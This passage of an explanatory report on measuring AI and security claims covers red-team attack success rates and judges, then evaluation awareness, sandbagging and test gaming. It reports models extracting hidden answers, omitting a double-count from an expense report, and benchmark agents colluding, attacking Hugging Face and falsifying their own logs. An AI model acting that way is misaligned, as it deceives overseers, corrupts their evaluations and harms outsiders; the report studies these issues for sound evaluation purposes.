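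A finding also has to be real to count as evidence. Only 82% of ARTEMIS's submissions were valid, or nine out of eleven, and the researchers found that AI agents raised more false alarms than people did. Because a language model's output varies, a weakness may appear in only three of ten repetitions of a test. It still counts as a weakness, but the report should give both numbers.

The AI agents had trouble with graphical interfaces, so when an agent finds no vulnerabilities, that is weak evidence about anything attackers can reach only through such an interface. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. At those prices, both vendors and attackers can afford longer searches than before.

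If two teams test a system independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it apparently finds about 40% of all weaknesses, and its eight findings suggest a total of about 20. Together the teams found 14 different weaknesses, so they missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. When both lists are empty, the method gives no estimate.

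Security specialists differ on how much to rely on penetration tests. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* recommends them as "a great way of finding vulnerabilities". *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, from the software testing community Ministry of Testing, says they should not be the main way of finding them. It compares a penetration test to a financial audit, which checks that the finance team's daily work is sound. On this view, if a test finds twenty weaknesses, the main concern is that the vendor's own checks missed them. A clean report is strongest as evidence when the vendor can also show how it finds and fixes faults during the rest of the year.

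### Can anyone refute a claim of insecurity?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, formalized this asymmetry. A single breach refutes the claim that a system is secure, but no observation refutes the claim that it is insecure, because the breach may not have happened yet. For example, Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't show that the password is safe.

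The only other way to refute a claim that a system is insecure is to prove mathematically that it is secure. Cryptographers write such proofs, but they have to start from assumptions about attackers. Some assumptions limit what attackers can do, for example that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. If one of these is wrong, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. Other assumptions grant attackers an ability, such as stealing a file of encrypted passwords, and no observation would reveal that one of those was too pessimistic.

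Herley's main concern was the effect on security advice. Suppose a vendor tells a company that its chatbot isn't secure without the vendor's filter. If the company declines and nothing happens for five years, the vendor can still say that an attack is coming. Defences accumulate whether or not they work, because new attacks can justify adding them and no observation can justify removing them. The weaker claim that a filter "improves security" is just as hard to refute, since a defence may make no visible difference until an attack occurs, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a defence made a difference.

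The argument applies to claims with no time limit and no stated conditions, and Herley himself pointed out the remedy. A year without a break-in would refute the claim "An outsider will break into this system within a year." The claim "This filter halves the number of successful attacks on customer accounts" can also be refuted if the vendor states the conditions under which the difference should appear. Buyers can insist on refutable claims from sellers of both defences and AI systems.

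Even with a time limit, a security claim can be tested only if someone would notice a breach. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which is reasonable for an emptied bank account but less so for copied data or a forged invoice that the screener approved and nobody checked. Because such breaches may go unnoticed, a year without a reported breach may not refute a claim that a system is insecure, and a claim that it is secure may go unrefuted even after a breach.

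Most decisions don't require refutation. A clean report can't refute the claim that a system is insecure, but it can make that claim less probable. How much less depends on how often the same testers would find a fault in a system known to have one, which positive controls can measure. Many buyers also care more about how much effort an attack would take than whether the system is secure against everyone. If two testers break in after three days, attackers with the same skill and access probably won't need much longer. If the testers fail after three days, that doesn't establish a minimum time for an attack, because someone with a better idea might succeed in an hour.

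*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should and Imre Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems do. Each successful attack shows that something in the claim was wrong, and the developer can then revise it. This works only if the claim is specific. It's hard to imagine what would refute "industry-leading security", but an attack can refute "no client with an ordinary account can read another client's invoices", and the developer will then know what to repair.

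### Certified robustness

Testers can try only some of the ways to alter an input. For certain systems, mathematicians can cover all the alterations in a defined set at once. A classifier f is *certifiably robust* at an input x, within a distance ε, if there is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ no further than ε from x.

To see how such a proof works, suppose a very simple screener multiplies each of an invoice's features by a fixed weight, adds up the results and approves the invoice if the total is above zero. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the total can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Take an invoice with a total of 0.8 and weights whose sizes add up to 20. With ε = 0.03, the total can fall by at most 0.6, so the screener still approves the invoice under all of the infinitely many permitted alterations. With ε = 0.05, the total can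 fall by 1.0, which would take it below zero, so the certificate no longer holds.

Neural networks need more elaborate methods, but these also find a limit on the worst result within a defined set of changes. Many of them overestimate the worst case, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. Some rely on random sampling, and their certificates hold only at a stated confidence level.

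A certificate is stronger than any test report for attacks within its set, because it covers even those that nobody has thought of, but it guarantees nothing about attacks outside the set. If the set consists of small changes to the brightness of pixels, it excludes a rotated page, a phone photo and an invented supplier. A fraudster has no reason to stay within the set. Herley described the same limitation in security proofs, which fail when an attacker does something that the defenders' model doesn't include.

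A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the answer may be wrong. If the screener approves a fraudulent invoice with a large margin, the certificate proves that it will also approve slightly altered copies. Developers therefore often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases that the system gets right and has a certificate for. That share comes from a sample, so applying it to next year's invoices still requires a linking assumption.

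A model's robustness to changes in text is much harder to certify than its robustness to changes in pixels. A developer may be able to prove how a model responds to a defined set of small changes to a sentence, such as swapping a few words for synonyms. But an attacker can rewrite the whole request, and there is no agreed measure of distance that would include every dangerous rewording. Buyers of general-purpose chatbots and agents will therefore mostly see test results, most commonly the attack success rate.

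### Goals and attempts

"Attack success rate" usually means the share of attack *goals* achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A goal might be to get one particular harmful answer, and testers may try many times to get it. If the tries are independent, the chance of achieving a goal is the pass@k of reliability testing, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with the attacker in place of the user who can retry. As the table shows, a goal with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of being achieved at least once in 392 tries.

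| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

In a published comparison of two attack methods on the same version of Meta's Llama 2 model, the researchers who proposed the newer method reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for the older one. But for each goal, they sampled 392 responses with the new method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and judged only that one. With the older method, they generated and judged a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new method may be better, but these percentages don't establish that.

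They then ran their own tests on two Llama 2 models, with 100 harmful prompts and 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chose its words. With one try per prompt, the success rate was about 20% at nearly every setting. With 49 tries, it rose as the randomness increased. At the more random settings, many prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, while others became less likely to work. The average success rate for a single try therefore hardly changed, but the prompts that had gained a small chance were much more likely to work at least once in 49 tries.

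Two systems can look equally secure after one try and very different after fifty. Suppose that attacks on one system always achieve the same 20 of 100 goals and never achieve the other 80, while attacks on another system have a 20% chance of achieving each goal on every try. Both systems have a 20% attack success rate after one try. After 50 tries, the rate is still 20% for the first system but almost 100% for the second. The first is also easier to repair, because its developer can see which 20 goals to block.

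Repeated tries can also make an attack method look more effective than it is. A large study gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries per goal, but gave its baseline, the unaltered prompts, only one. The study's best method had an 88% success rate on one Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from the same model to each of the study's 160 unaltered prompts and reached 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of many methods may come from the number of tries.

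Researchers may calculate attack success rates differently even when they use the same label. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 10%. In some studies, researchers also tuned the attacks on the prompts they later used for scoring, which tends to give a higher rate than fresh prompts would. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

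The right number of tries depends on the threat model. Someone attacking a free model on their own computer can try thousands of times, so a figure for one try would greatly understate the risk. A fraudster who submits forged invoices may get only a few tries before a rejected one attracts attention. A useful report gives the success rate at several numbers of tries, so readers can find the one closest to their situation. These rates should come from the actual results for each goal, because the formula can't be applied to an average. In the example of the two systems with a 20% score, it would be right for one and badly wrong for the other.

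### What counts as a success

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, testers have to specify which outputs count as failures, which population of goals they are sampling, and the conditions of the attack. The paper calls this specification a *probabilistic threat model*. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and both rates measure them well. *Red Teaming*, an earlier abstract on the same subject, advised more bluntly that such rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems".

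The goals in an attack test may not be harmful. The 160 prompts in the large study were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden, not to do it. With prompts like these, a helpful and harmless answer counts as a successful attack. In some categories, between 80% and 94% of the unaltered prompts counted as successful at the first try.

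Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a model complies with 60% of prompts about fraud and 20% of those about weapons, it may be more vulnerable to requests about fraud, or the fraud prompts may be easier to answer. Nobody has a standard way to make prompts in different categories equally difficult. The comparison would make sense if both sets were random samples of real users' prompts, because the rates would then measure how often the model fails in practice.

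The judge that decides whether each output is a success can also be wrong. Testers describe its errors with two rates:

- the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes;
- the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of real failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

If α is the true probability of success and testers judge one response per goal, then

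expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term counts the successes the judge recognised, and the second counts its false alarms. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Yet the first system has an expected score of 60% and the second 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, which gives 0.46. A buyer would see a lead of 14 percentage points that comes entirely from the judge, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain.

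Judges treat systems differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of rules as the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The same study found that both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. Other researchers have found that judge models favour their own output, and that some attacks produce nonsensical answers that judges count as successes.

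False alarms matter most for systems that are nearly secure. If attacks on a system truly succeed 1% of the time, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the expected score is 5.85%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false. The problem gets worse with repeated tries. If a judge checks every output and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones at random, a system that never gives a harmful answer still has a 98% chance of being counted as failing a goal within 392 tries. Anyone who reports a success rate over many tries should therefore have people check the successes, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

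If testers know the judge's error rates on a particular system, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. To measure the judge's error rates, experts have to mark a sample of outputs from each system and, if attack methods differ, from each method. The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough, since it was 80% for both systems. The experts also need a written definition of success before they start, or they may disagree about which outputs count as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers often can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records, so a vendor should save every output.

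They don't apply these demands to all red teaming. Much of it is meant to produce what they call an "existence proof", an example of a failure nobody had foreseen, and one confirmed example is enough for that. The vendor needs a valid measurement when it turns the examples into a percentage and compares it with a competitor's or with its own from last year.

### Attackers who adapt

Even with better judging, a success rate from a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how well a vendor's defence withstands real attackers, who can study it. The attacks in the set were written before the defence was built. Nasr and colleagues found that 12 published defences mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

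The results show that a near-zero attack success rate on stored attacks is poor evidence of security against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. A defence may still stop people who copy an old attack from the internet, which could make it worthwhile for some products. The results also don't rank the 12 defences, because the tests differed between defences.

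Attack sets also lose value with age. Researchers collect prompts that worked against some earlier model. Once the prompts are public, developers can train their models to refuse them, with or without meaning to, just as they can train on accuracy benchmark questions. A model may also easily recognise a familiar attack as part of a test. A falling success rate on an old list may therefore reflect better security in general or better preparation for that list, and results from that list alone can't show which.

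Stored attacks remain useful for checking that an update has not brought back an old fault. A vendor can run them overnight after each change, and any attack that succeeds deserves attention. The reader should treat a run with no successful attacks as a minimum requirement, and also check the date of the attack list, whether the developer trained on it, and whether people who knew how the defence worked ran a separate test.

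A screener that rejects every invoice has an attack success rate of zero, but it also blocks legitimate invoices from ordinary users. A report on a new filter should therefore give both the share of attacks it stops and the share of legitimate requests it blocks, measured on the same version.

### Retests after a fix

Vendors often answer a bad report with a second one showing that the testers repeated their attacks after the repair and none worked. If the attacks worked reliably before the repair, this is good evidence that the vendor has blocked them, but much weaker evidence that the vendor has removed the cause. For example, a filter that recognises the wording of ten reported prompts would pass the retest but might miss an eleventh prompt that exploits the same weakness.

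Chance can make a retest look good even when the vendor has changed nothing. Suppose testers send 1,000 attack prompts, each with a 5% chance of success on any try. About 50 succeed. If the testers later repeat only those 50 on the same system, they should expect two or three successes. The success rate appears to fall from 100% to about 5% because they retested only the prompts that happened to work the first time. To avoid this error, they can run each of the 50 prompts several times on both the old and repaired versions and compare the success rates.

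A sound retest also includes a new search for weaknesses. The testers should know what the vendor changed, try to get around those changes, and have about as much time and access as in the first round. If the first round lasted ten days and found three weaknesses, a two-day second round that finds none gives the reader little information.

Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the New South Wales government, recommends a penetration test before and after a service goes live and after any significant change. It also warns that secure technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. For an AI product, a significant change could be a new model, a rewritten prompt, a looser filter or access to another tool. A security report should therefore state the exact version tested and the test dates, and the vendor should list everything it has changed since.

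## Systems that recognise or exploit a test

An engineer who tests a kettle assumes that it will boil water the same way in a customer's kitchen. This assumption is so safe that test reports rarely mention it. A famous exception came to light in 2015, when American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

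More trials don't solve this problem. Suppose one invoice screener is always careful and another is careful only when it recognises a test. Both get through 1,000 test invoices without an error, so the clean result doesn't change the odds that a given screener is one rather than the other. Even if the vendor drew the invoices at random from real use, the linking assumption would fail if something else about the setup revealed that it was a test.

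Three different things can go wrong:

- *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The screener might pick up on the fact that every invoice in the test has the same date. This does no harm unless its verdicts change as a result.
- *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance. An agent might hide its skill at breaking into computers, and its developer would then see no need for safeguards.
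- *Exploiting the scoring rule* means getting a good score without doing the task. If the file names reveal which invoices are fraudulent, the screener can score 100% without reading one.

These problems bias results in different directions. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test looks safer than it is, a sandbagging model looks less capable, and a model that exploits the scoring usually looks more capable.

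### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can ask a model whether it is in a test, count how often it mentions the possibility unprompted, or look for a sign of recognition in its internal activity. The three methods produce very different results.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 openly available models sort conversations into tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. But many models were only recognising the format of a benchmark question. When the researchers used material in which both tests and real requests could look like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622, and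 one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

Newer commercial models are better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models would sabotage safety research when they work as research assistants in an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which also covers whether models can tell the simulated scenarios from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports AISI's results for that model. Claude Opus 5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs of the main evaluation. When AISI showed it pairs of real data and synthetic copies and asked which was real, it answered correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that rarely mentions the possibility of a test may therefore still be able to recognise one.

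*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what models write with their internal activity. It uses a *probe*, a simple formula applied to that activity, to separate test prompts from real ones in six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale as before. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the prompts the probe rated as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a mention of testing. The probe may also have responded partly to format, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones came from chats.

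Training can make models mention more often that they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Heidari and colleagues found a smaller rise in the open model Olmo3-32B, from 0.9% of replies before fine-tuning to 6.1% in the final version. The trend across successive commercial models is less clear. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significantly more mentions from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. A month later it reported fewer from Claude Opus 5 and didn't know why. High rates can make a test unusable. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

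### Does recognition change behaviour?

The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Measured bias fell for almost all the models tested.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those that came with a warning that a grader would assess the response. Compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real, so some models may become more cautious whenever a prompt stresses that the answer matters, not just when they are told they are being observed. Other framings raised compliance, and one model's rose by 30 percentage points when the request was hypothetical.

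A note in the prompt also differs from a model's own suspicion that it is being tested. To study such suspicion, Anthropic weakened the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its behavioural tests. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated with misuse modestly more often, while most other results changed little. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. If the second explanation is correct, weakening the signals damages a useful defence, and the original results may still hold in real use.

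Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but nobody can yet use a measured rate of awareness to correct a safety score. Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness and its effects was significant. AISI gives a similar caveat about its own good results for Claude Opus 5, because the model might recognise the scenario and act on that without mentioning it.

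### Deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability needs to check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic did this by having a grader model read 850 transcripts from tests of Claude Opus 5 and closely related versions. The tests covered chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. The grader scored 18 transcripts above the minimum for suspicious or strange behaviour. In 16 of those, the tested model found a way to gain extra points but decided not to use it because that would be gaming the test. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

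Those 16 cases lowered the score for a reason most buyers would welcome, and they show that a falling score doesn't prove concealment. The check was light, as Anthropic says. It relied on the transcripts, so it could miss a model that underperformed without writing down its intention. A positive control, such as running the check on a model trained to underperform, would show how often it misses deliberate underperformance.

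Developers can also train a model on examples of the task, which may force it to show an ability it was hiding. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that this might work when people can supply the examples, as they can for known software vulnerabilities. It can't reveal skill at a kind of attack that nobody has discovered, because there are no examples to train on.

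### When cheating decides the score

METR (2026) ran into the third problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same agent program. Its estimate of the 50% time horizon depended on what it did with those runs:

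| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The same model, tasks and attempts therefore gave results that differ more than twentyfold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

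Counting runs in which a model cheated as failures can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three resulting estimates robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

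A customer who wants to know whether the model will do honest work should look at the first row and also ask for the rate of cheating. METR adds that this rate can depend on the testers' prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a developer might lower it for a test without changing how the model behaves for customers.

Anthropic describes a case that was harder to detect than the cheating METR counted. An early version of Claude Opus 5 was auditing expenses, and its prompt did not mention grading. The model identified two rules that covered the same receipt and wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and point out the overlap. At the same moment, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", though such translations can be wrong. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap,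 contrary to what a reader of the visible reasoning would have expected.

### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks and had meant to isolate them all from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Many were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution.

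The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained a solution, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small altered passages, in which the log showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. Auditors usually check everything else against the log. If the system under test can influence its own log, that log is closer to a statement by the vendor, and testers need a second record that the system cannot reach.

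Isolation affects the statistics as well as the safety of outsiders. If 1,200 agents share discoveries and divide up the work, their results are not 1,200 independent trials. OpenAI's plan also called for separate agents, so a test report should explain how the testers confirmed that runs were separate in practice.

### Lower and upper bounds on capability

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. If a model completes a task, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, a better prompt, more training or a different set of tools might let it succeed. (This is a bound on ability, and differs from the statistical upper bound on a failure rate, which describes one fixed setup.)

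GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating the 5% as the model's limit would have understated its ability by a factor of 20. A model may also pick up a missing skill from material it reads during a task, so a list of the skills it lacks isn't enough to determine what it could do.

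How much this matters depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to train the model further. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model. If the worry is that the model will act against its developer, testers have to do more than outperform human attackers, because the model might use abilities that no person managed to draw out.

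The argument shows that a failed attempt can't prove inability. Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that it isn't even strong evidence, but how strong it is depends on the effort behind the attempt. Months of failed attempts by skilled people who also trained the model further should be much stronger evidence than a single run with a poor setup, at least about what attackers with fewer resources could do. A safety case that rests on inability therefore needs a record of what the testers tried.

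Lower bounds need checking too. When GPT-5.6 Sol passed a long task by extracting the answer, it did not demonstrate the ability to do the task, so "over 270 hours" is not a lower bound on its skill at software work.

### Can behaviour show that something is absent?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, by Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs (2026), extends the argument from a model's abilities to its aims. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but most of the available evidence comes from watching its outputs. A model that conceals an objective throughout the tests leaves the same record as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when outsiders can't reproduce the check or the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

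They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has an ability, or to set limits on its bias or its robustness to specified changes. They object to using such tests to claim that something is absent inside the model.

This argument is hard to fault as logic, but it describes a model that never gives itself away. A model that gave itself away in one test in a hundred would probably do so at least once in several hundred independent tests, so clean results are evidence against a deceptive model that slips that often. But nobody knows how often a deceptive model would slip, and training that punishes visible slips could make them rarer without removing the underlying objective.

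One response is to make tests more realistic. AISI credits its realism methods for how rarely Claude Opus 5 mentioned being tested. The vendor of a narrow product can go further by adding forged invoices to a client's ordinary queue, where little would distinguish them from the rest. A test of sabotage in an AI laboratory is harder to disguise because opportunities to do serious damage are unusual. AISI acknowledges that its scenarios have higher stakes than the real data it compares them with, which probably helps models tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu add that aviation can rely on tests partly because physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and that no comparable limits are known for advanced AI.

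Another reply is to look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, however, only about one flag in eleven will be correct. They concede that a probe can give repeatable results without measuring the property that matters, and that relying on probes could therefore replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. They want three kinds of evidence to agree: a probe, an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to be responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. For the largest models, the last two are still mostly aspirational, and outside auditors seldom have the access they would need.

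Developers can also monitor a model after release, which avoids having to predict its behaviour in use from a test. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. That figure excludes any attempts the monitor missed. In one test of monitoring, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without arousing suspicion, and it succeeded in roughly 4–5% of attempts under realistic conditions. The monitor's miss rate could be higher than that, because attempts also fail when the model can't complete the side task.

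METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Herley's complaint about claims of insecurity applies here, since behaviour alone can't settle whether a model is dangerous if both good and bad behaviour are compatible with danger. METR says someone would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check whether training had improved the model or only its ability to evade the monitors.

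The remaining response is to claim less. Seth and Sankarapu propose claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", whose results an outsider can check on cases the developer hasn't seen. For example, although a vendor can't show that its invoice screener has no hidden objectives, it can show that the screener approved none of the 3,000 forged invoices that the client mixed into the screener's normal work over six months, and that the screener had no access to the log.

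## Studies that compare test scores with results in use

Researchers can test a linking assumption directly. They take a system with a known test score, change something that will be different in use, and measure how far the result moves. For the invoice screener, they have four main options:

- build a second set of test invoices from the same archive, following the same rules as before;
- run the screener at another company;
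- give the screener to randomly chosen clerks and compare their work with that of clerks who don't have it;
- ask fraud specialists to recheck verdicts that an automatic test marked as correct.

A second test set shows whether the score depended on the original invoices. A test at another company covers different suppliers and a different way of keeping records. A trial includes the people who have to act on the verdicts. Expert review uses the client's definition of a correct answer instead of the test's.

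### A new test built to the old recipe

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photos that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos from the same website and a similar period, and hired people through the same online service to check the labels. The new test sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

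Every program scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The program with the highest score on the original ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The leader on CIFAR-10 fell less, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. A vendor that had used the old CIFAR-10 score to claim "wrong in under 2% of cases" would have understated the error rate on the new images by more than half.

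Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the 95% interval for a score on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way. Another possibility is that developers had gradually fitted their programs to the original images by keeping whatever raised the score. In that case the newest programs should have lost the most, since they came after the most years of tuning. In fact they lost less than the older ones. On ImageNet the new score was roughly

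1.11 × old score − 20.2 points,

so each point of progress on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, despite all their care. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the programs got almost exactly their original scores.

The ranking hardly changed. On the new ImageNet test, the program that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, while the programs ranked 64th and 65th kept their places. A buyer who had used the original ImageNet scores to choose between programs would have chosen well, but would have been about 11 points too optimistic in expecting 83% accuracy, even though the task, the source of the photos and the labelling instructions were the same.

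The result also complicates the search for contamination, which relies on new questions being as hard as the old ones. Even carefully repeating the original method didn't produce equally hard questions here, though testing many models can help to distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty.

### The same model in another hospital

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

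In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random stay with sepsis above a random stay without it, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic had reported a substantially higher AUC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 at other hospitals, so a good result at one hospital was weak evidence of how the model would perform at another.

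In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on them can score well without telling the doctor anything new.

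In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own checks at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and uses the scores the model produced while in service. The last two columns show results when each site sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

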